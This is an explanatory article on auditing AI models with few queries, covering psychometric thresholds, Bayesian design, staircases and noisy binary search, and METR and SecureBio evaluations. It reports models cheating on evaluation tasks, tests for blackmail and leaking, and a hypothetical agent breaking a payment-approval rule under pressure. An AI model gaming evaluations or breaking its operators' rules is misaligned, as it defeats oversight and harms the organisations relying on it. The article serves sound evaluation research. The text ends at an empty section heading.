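# Auditing AI Models with Few Queries: Adaptive Methods for Finding Behavioral Thresholds and Failure Boundaries

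## What auditing a model with few queries means

In an AI audit, someone other than the company that built a model examines it. The auditor sends the model inputs, reads the outputs and reports how the model behaves: how often it refuses, under what conditions it cheats, and which requests make it fail. Auditors can rarely try every input they would like to. Two older fields have methods for this problem, and both use earlier results to choose the next test. Psychophysics, the study of how sensation depends on physical stimuli, has methods for finding the faintest tone a listener can hear in a short series of trials. Bayesian experimental design has rules for picking the measurement expected to provide the most information.

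A hypothetical auditor is testing an agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools. The agent pays a company's invoices, and its instructions forbid any payment above $10,000 without a second signature. The auditor suspects that the agent will break this rule if pressed hard enough, so she writes versions of one task at 13 levels of pressure. At level 1, an invoice simply arrives. At level 7, a manager adds that the supplier will stop deliveries tomorrow. At level 13, the manager writes that the company will fail tonight and that nobody can reach the second signatory. The auditor wants to find the level at which the agent breaks the rule half the time, and she has eight days of access and money for 400 runs.

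A query is one input she sends together with the answer; for an agent, it is one complete run. Her 400 runs are her query budget, and the 13 degrees of pressure are stimulus levels. The psychometric function is the curve that gives the probability of a behavior at each level. She is looking for a behavioral threshold, the level at which that curve reaches a stated probability, here 50%.

She also has only black-box access, which means she can send inputs and see outputs but can't see the model's weights or internal activity. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines three access levels. The lowest, AL1, combines black-box access with minimal information about the model. AL2 adds grey-box access, which can include log-probabilities (the model's numerical odds for each next piece of text) and fine-tuning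 on the evaluator's own data. AL3 adds access to activations and gradients. The level affects how many queries an audit needs. An evaluator with log-probabilities can read off the odds of a short answer, while a black-box auditor must estimate them by asking repeatedly and counting the answers. Log-probabilities help much less with an agent, whose decision to pay may come at the end of a long chain of steps.

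Black-box access can still be extensive. When METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI supplied the final version and a "railfree" variant without the usual refusals, along with the model's raw written reasoning. All of this counts as black-box access on Charnock and colleagues' scale.

### Why queries are scarce

The first limit is time. METR received GPT-5 four weeks before its release in August 2025. Its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November took two weeks, and the dates METR published show how little of such a window may be usable. An early checkpoint (a saved version of the model) arrived on November 4 and another on November 7. On November 11 OpenAI told METR that the later checkpoint was the final one. The next day it told METR that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and that METR should ideally rerun its evaluations.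 METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report on November 14. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, had two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 from April 2 to April 9, 2026. The outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one week, according to Charnock and colleagues. Under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations.

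Auditors who get no early access must test the commercial product. Charnock and colleagues point out that the product's rate limits can keep auditors from collecting enough answers for a statistically significant result, and that its safeguards can hide what the underlying model would do. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that most third-party assessments relied on public information and publicly accessible products.

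Agent runs are also expensive. METR allowed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max up to 32 million tokens (the fragments of text by which companies meter use) per attempt, although the benefit beyond 5 million was modest. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, a run that used the whole allowance would cost $32, and 1,300 such runs would cost $41,600. Evaluators do not always pay for this themselves. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and tokens. The company being evaluated then partly determines the size of the query budget.

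Then someone has to judge the answers. In the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max evaluation, an automated monitor read 385 runs and flagged 27 as possible cheating. METR's staff reviewed the 27 by hand and confirmed 14. The main result was a "time horizon", the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the model completes half the time. Scoring the 14 runs, about 4% of the total, as failures lowered it from roughly 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the scoring made a much larger difference. METR's estimate was about 11 hours with cheating scored as failure, 71 hours with the cheating runs left out, and more than 270 hours with cheating scored as success. METR regarded none of the three as a robust measurement. Judging errors are a particular concern for an auditor with few queries, because each wrong label is a larger share of her data.

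Few-query methods matter most where a query is a long agent run or where an expert has to read the answer. Some queries can be run in bulk. SecureBio asked GPT-5.5 each of the 322 questions in its virology test at least ten times, which produced over 3,000 answers. But in the open-ended part of the same assessment, three biologists talked with the model for a total of about 22 hours.

Some evaluators gained much more access to AI companies in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a METR team. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six of its staff working inside OpenAI for four months under scoped access rules. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including Apollo. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the agreements but judged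 that they fall short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had pledged. Greater access for evaluators does not always give the public more evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

Embedded evaluators still need to limit their queries. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that waiting for the final checkpoint is too late because some serious incidents arise much earlier in development. An evaluator who accepts this will want to repeat the same measurement at many checkpoints, and each checkpoint needs its own queries. A method that finds a threshold in 400 runs instead of 1,300 would save 9,000 runs over ten checkpoints.

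The number of auditors is also about to grow. On December 3, 2026, the White House said that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31 to monitor model safety, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027. The pledges are voluntary, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) notes that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

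### Four things an auditor may want to know

Whether a query is useful depends on what the auditor is trying to learn, and reports on model behavior do not always distinguish between the possible goals.

An auditor may want to estimate the average rate of a behavior over a collection of inputs. For example, in SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the model refused 66% of the high-risk prompts in a biological set and correctly answered 99% of the safe ones. Such an average depends on the collection as well as the model. If the test had included more borderline requests, the 66% would probably have been different with no change in the model. To estimate the average, the auditor needs queries that represent the collection fairly.

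The invoice auditor wants a threshold instead. METR's time horizon is the best-known measurement of this type, with task length as the scale and success as the behavior. METR had GPT-5.1-Codex-Max attempt the tasks in a suite of 170 and fitted a curve to success against length. The curve crosses 50% at a task length of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes, and crosses 80% at about 30 minutes. METR attributes much of the interval's width to the choice of tasks, and repeating the same tasks more often or in a cleverer order would do little to reduce that part.

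When failure depends on several features of the input at once, a threshold becomes a boundary. The failure region is the set of inputs on which the probability of failure exceeds a stated level, and the failure boundary is the edge of that region. SecureBio's biologists came across a boundary of this kind in their conversations with GPT-5.5. The model would discuss concepts but withhold practical detail, so refusals seemed to begin somewhere between conceptual and practical requests. A more benign framing could weaken the refusals. The point of refusal therefore depended on at least how practical the request was and how the person framed it, so a single number could not describe it. The biologists reported this as a qualitative impression, without probabilities.

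Finally, an auditor may need only one example of a rare failure, to prove that it can happen. Representative sampling is a poor way to find one. If the invoice agent leaks a password in one run out of 1,000, the chance that 400 ordinary runs contain no leak is 0.999⁴⁰⁰, or about 67%. Searching for inputs that make the failure likely works better, but the number of failures found this way doesn't estimate how often they happen in ordinary use. A few clean runs are also weak evidence that a failure is rare. METR ran GPT-5.1-Codex-Max ten times on each of three scenarios that tempt a model into blackmail, leaking or letting a person die, and saw no misaligned action. A model that misbehaved in 26% of runs on one of these scenarios would still produce ten clean runs there about 5% of the time.

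These goals compete for the same query budget. A procedure that searches for a 50% threshold collects most of its answers in situations where the agent breaks the rule about half the time, so the raw average of those answers will be near 50% even if the agent almost never breaks the rule in actual use. Publishing that average as the model's rate of rule-breaking would be a serious error, even though the data are sound.

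### Fixed and adaptive designs

The simplest plan for the invoice auditor is to run every level equally often. This is a fixed design, one that sets all queries in advance; psychophysics calls it the method of constant stimuli. Suppose she runs each of the 13 levels 100 times. If the agent breaks the rule with probability *p* at some level, the standard error of the proportion she observes there after *n* runs is

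√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*),

which is largest at *p* = 0.5. With *n* = 100 it is then 0.05, or 5 percentage points, and a 95% interval reaches about 10 points to either side. For this she has spent 1,300 runs, more than three times her budget. If she spreads her 400 runs evenly she gets about 31 per level and a standard error of up to 9 points.

Most of the 1,300 runs also go to levels that provide little information about the threshold. Suppose the true curve is logistic (S-shaped), with its 50% point at level 7, rising to 73% at level 8 and 88% at level 9, and falling symmetrically below level 7. The agent then breaks the rule in under 2% of runs at levels 1 to 3 and in over 98% at levels 11 to 13. By the hundredth run at level 1, the auditor has learned almost nothing she didn't know after the tenth. For a logistic curve of known steepness, the information one run gives about the position of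 the threshold is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*). Across all levels, the 800 runs outside levels 5 to 9 supply only about 14% of the information. About 400 runs, all at the threshold, would locate it as precisely as the full 1,300.

She cannot place all the runs near the threshold because she does not know where it is. An adaptive design comes close by using earlier answers to choose the next query, which concentrates the runs where the outcome is uncertain. If the agent were perfectly consistent, obeying at every level below the threshold and breaking the rule at every level above it, she could start in the middle and halve the range each time, and four runs would be enough to locate the threshold among 13 levels. But real models answer the same input differently on different occasions. One unlucky answer can permanently send a halving search into the wrong half, so a usable method must be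 able to recover from such answers. The saving over a fixed design will therefore be much smaller than the comparison of four runs with 1,300 suggests. In the illustration above, an adaptive design could cut the number of runs by at most a factor of a little over three, and the runs spent finding the area around the threshold reduce that saving.

Adaptive designs also take longer, because the auditor has to wait for results before choosing the next runs. With a fixed design, she can launch all the runs at once if the rate limits allow it. If a run takes four hours and she waits for each result before choosing the next level, she can finish only 48 of the 400 runs she can pay for in eight days. To complete all 400 in that time, she would have to send them in batches and adapt between batches.

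The argument for accepting these costs is that an answer at one level also tells the auditor about the others. If the agent breaks the rule nine times out of ten at level 6, there is little point in testing level 12. That inference needs four premises:

1. An ordered scale exists. The auditor can rank her inputs from less to more before she sees any answers.
2. The behavior rises along the scale. Raising the level never lowers the probability of the behavior, an assumption known as monotonicity.
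3. The answers are independent. At a given level, the outcome of one run does not change the chances in the next.
4. The model does not change. The same query has the same response probabilities throughout the audit, which is stationarity.

Psychophysicists developed their methods on human observers and physical quantities such as loudness, whose ordering is seldom disputed. The ordering is less certain for pressure in an email, because the auditor ranked her 13 messages by her own sense of what is pressing and the agent may respond to something else in them. For example, monotonicity could fail at the top of her scale if the message about bankruptcy looks so much like fraud that the agent becomes more careful. A fixed design would reveal this drop because it includes 100 runs at level 13, but an adaptive design that had settled around level 7 would miss it because it would not test level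 13.

Independence is easier to arrange, at least when each run begins in a fresh session with no memory of earlier runs. Within one long conversation, earlier queries can affect later answers. The auditor can only partly control stationarity. METR happened to learn of the bug in its checkpoint, but a company may also alter a model without telling anyone. An adaptive design is again more vulnerable to such changes, because it tests different levels at different times. If the agent becomes more compliant on the fifth day, when the auditor has moved from the extremes to the middle of the scale, she may mistake the change in the model for a feature of the curve.

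## Behavioral thresholds and the scale they are measured on

The curve in the invoice example started near 0 and ended near 1. Real behavior may do neither. A model may refuse a few harmless requests, or keep to a rule under any pressure an auditor can think up. The usual formula for a psychometric function therefore has four parameters:

*p*(*x*) = *g* + (1 − *g* − *l*) *F*(*b*(*x* − *t*)).

Here *x* is the stimulus level, *p*(*x*) is the probability of the behavior, *g* is the guess rate, *l* is the lapse rate, *b* is the slope and *t* is the threshold. *F* is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. Psychologists often fit a logistic, cumulative Gaussian or Weibull function (Zhang, 2025, *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves*). The calculations below use the logistic, *F*(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)), which equals 0.5 at *z* = 0.

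### The four parameters

Suppose an auditor asks a chatbot ten questions about a toxic gas and counts how many it refuses to answer. The question at level 1 is what industry uses the gas for, and the one at level 10 is how to produce it in quantity.

The threshold *t* is the level at which the refusal rate is halfway between its lowest and highest values. The slope *b* determines how steeply the refusal rate rises around that level. If *t* is 6, *b* is 2 and the curve runs from 0 to 1, the model refuses 12% of the time at level 5 and 88% of the time at level 7. If *b* is 0.5, the figures are 38% and 62%. The rate rises from 10% to 90% over about 4.4/*b* levels, which is about two levels when *b* is 2 and nearly the whole scale when *b* is 0.5.

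The guess rate *g* is the rate of refusals at the harmless end of the scale. It would be 0.1 if the model refused one in ten questions about industrial uses, perhaps because the name of the gas is enough to trigger a refusal. The term comes from experiments in which a listener must say which of two intervals contained a tone. Someone who hears nothing is still right half the time by guessing, so *g* is 0.5. The lapse rate *l* is the fraction of requests at the dangerous end that the model fails to refuse. If it answers 2% of the requests for a production recipe, *l* is 0.02. Lapses in human subjects are often moments of inattention, but in a safety audit a lapse may be the most important finding.

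With *g* = 0.1 and *l* = 0.02, the model refuses 54% of the time at *t*, so the 50% point is slightly below *t*. The difference hardly matters here, but it can be large. With *g* = 0 and *l* = 0.6, the refusal rate never exceeds 40%, so there is no 50% point, although the formula still has a *t*, the level at which refusals reach 20%.

### Where a query provides the most information

Statisticians measure how much an observation reveals about an unknown quantity by its Fisher information. For a yes-or-no answer, Zhang gives this as

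(*p*′)² / (*p*(1 − *p*)),

where *p*′ is the rate at which the probability changes with the stimulus level. Raising the threshold by a small amount changes *p* exactly as much as lowering the stimulus by the same amount, so the expression also measures the information about *t*. For a logistic curve with *g* = *l* = 0, *p*′ equals *b* *p*(1 − *p*), and the information in one query is

*b*² *p*(1 − *p*).

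A query gives the most information about the threshold at *p* = 0.5, where the information equals *b*²/4. A query at *p* = 0.88 gives 42% as much, and one at *p* = 0.98 gives less than 8%. The auditor would therefore need about thirteen queries at *p* = 0.98 to learn as much about the threshold as from one at *p* = 0.5.

The information from independent queries adds up. If all *n* of them were at the threshold, the standard error of the estimate would be about

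2/(*b*√*n*).

For the invoice auditor, with 400 runs, that is 0.1 levels if the slope is 1 and 0.5 levels if the slope is 0.2. Halving the slope quadruples the number of queries needed for the same precision, so locating a gradual change in behavior takes many queries with any method.

The formula assumes ideal placement and that the auditor knows the other three parameters. Queries at the threshold reveal almost nothing about the slope, because curves of every steepness pass through the same point there. The best levels for estimating the slope of a logistic curve are those where *p* is about 8% and 92%. To find *g* and *l*, she has to query the ends of the scale. Guesses and lapses also make queries in the middle less informative. With *g* = 0.1 and *l* = 0.02, a query at *t* gives about 22% less information about the threshold than it would if both were zero.

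### Task length as a scale

METR's time horizon is a threshold of this kind on the logarithm of human working time. In a March note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) gives the curve as

*p* = *F*(β(log *h* − log *T*)),

where *T* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the 50% time horizon and β is the slope. Success becomes likelier as tasks get shorter, so the scale runs from long tasks to short ones. Both *g* and *l* are zero. The 80% horizon follows from the same two parameters and equals *h*(1/4)^(1/β). GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's two horizons, 2 hours 42 minutes and about 30 minutes, imply a β of about 0.8. On such a shallow curve, tasks have to become roughly 200 times longer for success to fall from 90% to 10%.

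METR used a fixed design for this. Each model attempted the same 230 or so tasks, typically eight times each, for a total of about 1,800 runs per model.

Leaving out the lapse rate let occasional failures on very easy tasks distort the whole fitted curve. A logistic curve with *l* = 0 assigns such failures almost no probability, so the fitting procedure flattens the curve to make them more likely. METR demonstrated this with Claude Opus 4.6 by changing every attempt at a task under 15 minutes to a success. The altered record is strictly better than the real one, yet the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over 2 hours. One alternative METR tried was to multiply the predicted success rate by 0.995, which amounts to a lapse rate of 0.005. Across the reasonable curves it fitted to Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80%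 horizon by a factor of 2.

METR also compared how well the curves predicted results on task families left out of the fit. A logistic curve with one slope for all models did best, because the noise from estimating a separate slope for each model outweighed the benefit. An auditor with 400 queries has even more reason to use a slope from earlier measurements, provided that the earlier models and behavior resemble the ones she is auditing.

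The tasks' positions on the scale are also uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length. Where no human time was available, a researcher estimated the length, and 80% of those estimates fall within a factor of 4. The lengths of the longest tasks are likely to be overestimated, which inflates the horizons of the best models. One correction would reduce their 50% horizons by about 30%, but METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that a systematic error as large as the spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. Multiplying all task lengths by the same factor changes every threshold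 but not the ratios between them.

Equal steps along the scale may not correspond to equal steps in difficulty. METR assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* reanalyzed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models, letting the line bend but not turn downward. They estimated each task's difficulty from the models' successes and failures, the task's human time, and the family of tasks it belonged to. Their curve is close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A model therefore needs to improve much less to move its horizon from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

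Their curves predicted held-out results better than the straight line on all 12 measures they used. The gains came mostly from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of the new horizon estimates for those models fell outside METR's original 95% confidence intervals. For the strongest models, the different curves nearly coincided.

*BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) had found a good straight-line fit between the logarithm of human time and the difficulty inferred from model results. It used an earlier version of the same data, with 170 tasks, and the fit had an *R*² of 0.81, where 1 would be a perfect line. The two findings are compatible, because a line can fit well across a range from seconds to many hours and still be wrong within one part of it. Nguyen and Fithian also found that human time predicts difficulty well over the whole suite. But an auditor usually cares about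 the part around her threshold. Because information depends on the square of the slope, she needs nine times as many queries where the slope is a third of its usual value.

Nguyen and Fithian define the horizon for any success rate *q* as the task length at which the success curve equals *q*. The definition requires success to fall strictly as tasks get longer. Where the curve is nearly flat, many task lengths have almost the same success rate, so small errors in the rate become large errors in the horizon.

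The 13 levels of pressure in the invoice example are only ranks, which makes them a weaker scale than task length, which has a unit. If the auditor added two messages between levels 7 and 8, every later level would get a new number and the slope per level would change, even though the agent hadn't changed. The threshold would still fall at the same message. She should therefore publish the messages on either side of the threshold, because "level 7.4" has no meaning outside her own list.

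A scale can also have too few hard tasks to locate a threshold. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of November 20, reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. It also reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months, which is about tenfold growth in a year. METR's earlier suite had no task longer than 30 hours, so it would have had hardly any tasks beyond a 27-hour threshold to show the curve falling. Nguyen and Fithian warn that there is no reason in principle for longer tasks to continue the straight line, and the curve could flatten or steepen again.

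*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tests the model on tasks it must solve without first writing out its reasoning. GPT-6 Astra solved nearly the whole suite, so its 50% horizon could be anywhere from 8 minutes to an hour, and is most likely between 15 and 40 minutes. More runs on tasks the model almost always solves would narrow that interval very slowly.

### A scale that ends before the threshold

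A behavior can become more frequent along a scale without ever reaching 50%. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) tested whether a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, would obey an instruction not to use a particular word. Each of 2,500 prompts had one natural answer, such as "Paris" for the capital of France. Rana told the model to answer with exactly one English word and forbade the natural one, then collected 16 answers per prompt, 40,000 in total.

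Rana's stimulus level, "semantic pressure", is the probability that the forbidden word would have been the first word of the answer without the prohibition. It is a probability, so it can't go below 0 or above 1. Rana's fitted curve for the chance of breaking the rule is

*p* = *F*(−2.95 + 2.76 *x*).

In the notation used above, *b* is 2.76 and *t* is 2.95/2.76, or about 1.07, which is beyond the end of the scale. At the maximum pressure of 1, the curve reaches only about 45%. The raw results are consistent with this, since the model used the forbidden word in 5% of answers at pressures below 0.2 and in 44% at pressures of 0.8 or more. A lower threshold can still fall within the scale. For example, the curve reaches 25% at a pressure of about 0.67.

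An adaptive procedure set to find the 50% point would climb to the top of the scale and stay there. If the software then reported a threshold of 1.07, that figure would be an extrapolation to a level at which no prompt can exist. A sensible report would give the rate at the top of the scale and state that the threshold lies beyond it. An auditor can detect this problem by running a few queries at the highest level before starting the search.

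Rana calculated semantic pressure from the model's internal probabilities. A black-box auditor would have to ask each question repeatedly without the prohibition just to estimate its semantic pressure. The scale is also specific to one model, because another model may be more likely to answer with a different word.

Pressure predicted the average rate well but individual prompts badly. Rana also recorded the model's single most likely answer to each prompt. Among the 903 prompts with a pressure of at least 0.8, that answer contained the forbidden word for 438 and avoided it for 465. The prohibition lowered the word's probability by an average of 0.90 where the model obeyed, but by only 0.19 where it did not. Most of these prompts therefore had rates far from the 44% average, which combines prompts on which the model nearly always obeys with others on which it usually fails.

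### Psychophysical experiments on language models

In *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) gave models that accept images versions of the laboratory tasks from which the psychometric function comes. The models judged which of two patches had the higher contrast, which of two circles was larger, and whether a shape was round. The researchers varied the evidence from ambiguous to obvious. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the probability of each answer rose steadily with the evidence for it in all three tasks, and logistic curves fitted the choices well. This is good evidence that models can produce orderly psychometric functions when the experimenter controls a physical quantity.

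A preference between answers can also shift the 50% point. In the size task, Qwen was biased against answering that the lower circle was larger. When the circles were the same size, the fitted curve gave that answer a probability of only about 12.5%, and the lower circle had to be noticeably larger before the model chose it half the time. Gemma 4 12B had such a strong preference that the researchers excluded its results on this task. An auditor who asks an agent to choose between "pay" and "hold" could likewise find a threshold that depends partly on the labels or their order. Swapping them in half of the queries would expose the preference.

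Curves became much shallower when the evidence came from memory. Kumaran and colleagues asked Qwen which of two cities had more inhabitants, using 50,000 pairs of cities with over a million people each. The scale was the logarithm of the true population ratio. Qwen was right 61.8% of the time. It favored the option labeled A, choosing it half the time even when city A had only about 58% of city B's population. The population ratio is a good physical scale but a poor guide to what the model has learned about each city. Pressure on an agent is probably more like the city task than the circle task, because its effect depends on how the model interprets the text.

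These models also differ from human observers in where the randomness comes from. In the standard explanation of the S-shape, a person who sees the same faint light twice has two slightly different sensations, and the probability of a "yes" depends on how often the sensation exceeds some internal limit. As Kumaran and colleagues point out, a deterministic model computes identical scores for its possible answers whenever the input is identical. They therefore varied irrelevant features of the images, such as the exact positions of the objects, while keeping the evidence the same, so their curves describe how choices vary across different images at each level of evidence. Language models in ordinary use also pick words at random according to their computed probabilities, but that variation need not match the variation between inputs.

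The difference in scores rose roughly linearly with the evidence in Qwen's visual tasks, and did so on average for the cities. An auditor with access to log-probabilities could therefore see a model approaching its threshold before its answers changed.

Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025), in *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, used another classic type of experiment, in which the subject estimates a quantity. Nine models estimated the position of a marker on a line, the ratio of two line lengths, the distance between the ends of a path and the duration of a conversation. The models had access to their own earlier trials. Some models' estimates were biased toward the middle of the range, as people's are. Llama-4 Maverick showed this bias when estimating the ratio of two lines. The strongest models' errors were similar to or smaller than those of human participants.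 But accuracy in one format did not guarantee good use of others. For example, GPT-5 Mini was nearly perfect when it received the information as text but combined text and images inefficiently.

These experiments suggest that a scale could be distorted if an auditor builds it by asking a model to rate how much pressure each of her messages contains, though they did not measure refusal or rule-breaking. If the ratings shrink toward the middle, messages at the extremes will seem closer together than they are. The ratings may also depend on which other messages the model has just seen.

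### One wording or many

The invoice auditor wrote one message for each level, but she could have expressed the same pressure in many ways. "The supplier will stop deliveries tomorrow" and "tomorrow is the last day they'll ship to us" might affect the agent differently. Her threshold applies to the particular messages she wrote, but her readers will probably want to know how the agent responds to messages of that kind in general.

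In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) measured how much such choices can matter. They gave personality questionnaires to 13 open models with up to 14 billion parameters and assigned each model five personas in turn. They wrote the persona description, the instructions and the questionnaire item in five equivalent ways each, and used five sets of answer symbols, such as 1–5 or A–E. This gave 625 versions of the prompt for each persona and item. For most models, switching between two equivalent prompts shifted the distribution of answers by an average of half a step to a full step on a five-point scale. Instructions and answer symbols generally had larger effects than the wording of the items. For many items, even with 14-billion-parameter models, these supposedly irrelevant choices explained more of the variation in answers than the persona did.

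The size of this effect may not carry over to an audit. The researchers tested small models with reasoning turned off and read the answers from the probabilities of the answer symbols. They also used personality questionnaires, which are very different from invoices. Still, the study gives an auditor good reason to measure the variation between wordings rather than assume it is small.

Variation in wording changes the meaning of the psychometric function. Suppose every wording of the 13 messages has a steep curve, with *b* = 2, and the thresholds of different wordings are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 levels. The curve for a single wording rises from 10% to 90% over about two levels. The average curve over all wordings has a slope of about 0.74 and takes about six levels to rise the same amount. Someone who saw only the average curve might conclude that the agent behaves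 inconsistently over a wide range of pressure, when its behavior changes abruptly with any one wording.

METR's data have this structure, with tasks in place of wordings. Nguyen and Fithian looked at sets of repeated runs, each by one model on one task. If success depended only on task length and independent chance, about 60% of these sets should have been all successes or all failures, but 83% were. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours will therefore succeed almost every time on some two-hour tasks and fail almost every time on others, rather than having an even chance on each.

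Repeated runs on one input then estimate the threshold for the whole population less precisely than the formula 2/(*b*√*n*) suggests. In the example with a slope of 2, 400 ideally placed runs on a single wording would locate its threshold with a standard error of 0.05 levels, but that threshold would typically lie about 2 levels from the population average. Splitting the 400 runs evenly among 20 randomly chosen wordings would estimate the average with a standard error of about 0.45 levels at best, nearly all of it due to differences between wordings.

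## Staircases and noisy binary search

Binary search halves the remaining range with each answer, which is how four runs would locate a perfectly consistent agent's threshold among 13 levels. Longer scales require few extra queries. Suppose an auditor has 1,000 questions ordered from least to most dangerous, and a chatbot answers every question below some level and refuses the rest. If she starts with question 500 and keeps halving the range, ten queries are enough to find the threshold, because ten answers can distinguish 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possibilities.

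Now suppose that each answer has a 10% chance of pointing to the wrong side of the threshold. Ten single queries then lead to the right level only 35% of the time, because all ten answers have to be correct. If she asks each question five times and follows the majority, her chance of success rises to about 92%, but she needs 50 queries.

Information theory sets a lower limit for any method. An answer that is always right carries up to one bit. An answer that is wrong with probability *e* carries at most 1 − *H*(*e*) bits, where

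*H*(*e*) = −*e* log₂ *e* − (1 − *e*) log₂(1 − *e*).

For *e* = 0.1 this comes to 0.53 bits. Identifying one level among 1,000 takes log₂ 1,000, or just under 10 bits, so she needs at least about 19 queries to do it reliably. Gretta and Price (2023) prove in *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* that this limit is tight when the number of levels is large.

### Probabilistic bisection

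Binary search rules out half of the remaining levels after each answer, while probabilistic bisection only makes the levels on one side less probable. *Probabilistic bisection converges almost as quickly as stochastic approximation* (Frazier, Henderson and Waeber, 2016) describes the procedure. The auditor starts by giving every level the same probability of being the threshold, then queries the median, the level with half of the probability on each side. If answers are right with probability *p*, she multiplies the probabilities of the levels on the side the answer points to by 2*p* and those on the other side by 2(1 − *p*). Then she queries the new median.

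With *p* = 0.9, the multipliers are 1.8 and 0.2. If the chatbot refuses question 500, the probability that the threshold is in the lower half rises from 50% to 90%, and the new median is near question 278. If the chatbot then answers question 278, the probability of the upper half rises from 10% to 18%, and the next query is near question 401. A wrong answer means the auditor needs more queries, but later answers can correct it.

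When *p* is the same at every level, the error shrinks exponentially with the number of queries. Real models do not meet this condition, because close to a 50% threshold the chatbot refuses about half the time and each answer is nearly random. On a logistic curve with a slope of 1, an answer one level from the threshold points the wrong way 27% of the time and carries at most 0.16 bits of information. Where the error rate is 45%, the maximum is 0.007 bits.

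Frazier and colleagues solve this by repeating the query at one level until refusals outnumber answers, or the reverse, by more than chance would explain. The auditor updates her probabilities only after that. If she wants at most 10% of these verdicts to be wrong, the test they propose needs at least eight identical responses. At a level where the chatbot refuses 60% of the time, it typically needs about 380 queries, nearly the whole budget of the invoice auditor. The error still shrinks exponentially with the number of levels visited, but with the total number of queries *n* it shrinks slightly more slowly than 1/√*n*.

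Gretta and Price avoid this problem by accepting any level where the probability is close enough to the target, say between 40% and 60%, because levels near the threshold may be practically indistinguishable. They compare the task to finding the dose of a poison that kills half of a population. Even with this tolerance, the hardest curve, which jumps from 40% to 60% at the threshold, requires about 340 queries for 1,000 levels. In their simulations, their algorithm needed fewer queries than binary search with repeated questions when there were at least 1,000 levels. With a billion levels, binary search needed 2.3 times as many queries, but an auditor with 13 messages has little to gain from the algorithm.

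### The staircase

Staircases do without a probability for each level. Psychophysicists have used them for decades, and the evidence for them comes from proofs, simulations and human listeners rather than language models. Levitt (1971), in *Transformed Up-Down Methods in Psychoacoustics*, sets out the simplest version, which looks like this for refusals:

1. Start at the level that seems likeliest to be the threshold.
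2. After a refusal, move one step down, to a milder question. After an answer, move one step up.
3. Record each reversal, a level at which the direction changes.
4. Stop after at least six or eight reversals and average their levels, using as many peaks as valleys.

The ten questions about a toxic gas range from industrial uses at level 1 to large-scale production at level 10. A staircase that starts at level 8 might go as follows, with R for a refusal, A for an answer and the reversals in bold.

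| Query | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 8 | 7 | 6 | **5** | 6 | **7** | 6 | **5** | **6** | **5** | 6 | 7 | **8** | 7 | **6** | **7** |
| Result | R | R | R | A | A | R | R | A | R | A | A | A | R | R | A | R |

The eight reversals, at levels 5, 7, 5, 6, 5, 8, 6 and 7, average 6.1. The answer at level 7 on query 12 was probably a fluke, since the model refused the other four times at that level. That answer moved the staircase up to level 8, and the next refusals brought it back down.

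If the true curve is logistic with its threshold at 6 and a slope of 1, these 16 queries contain enough information for a standard error of about 0.55 levels. A fixed design with queries spread evenly over the ten levels would need about 33 to match that. Averaging the reversals is crude, but Levitt reports simulations in which it was more efficient than fitting a curve by maximum likelihood in experiments of fewer than 30 trials. The average is biased, however, if the curve is not roughly symmetric around the threshold.

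### Where a staircase settles

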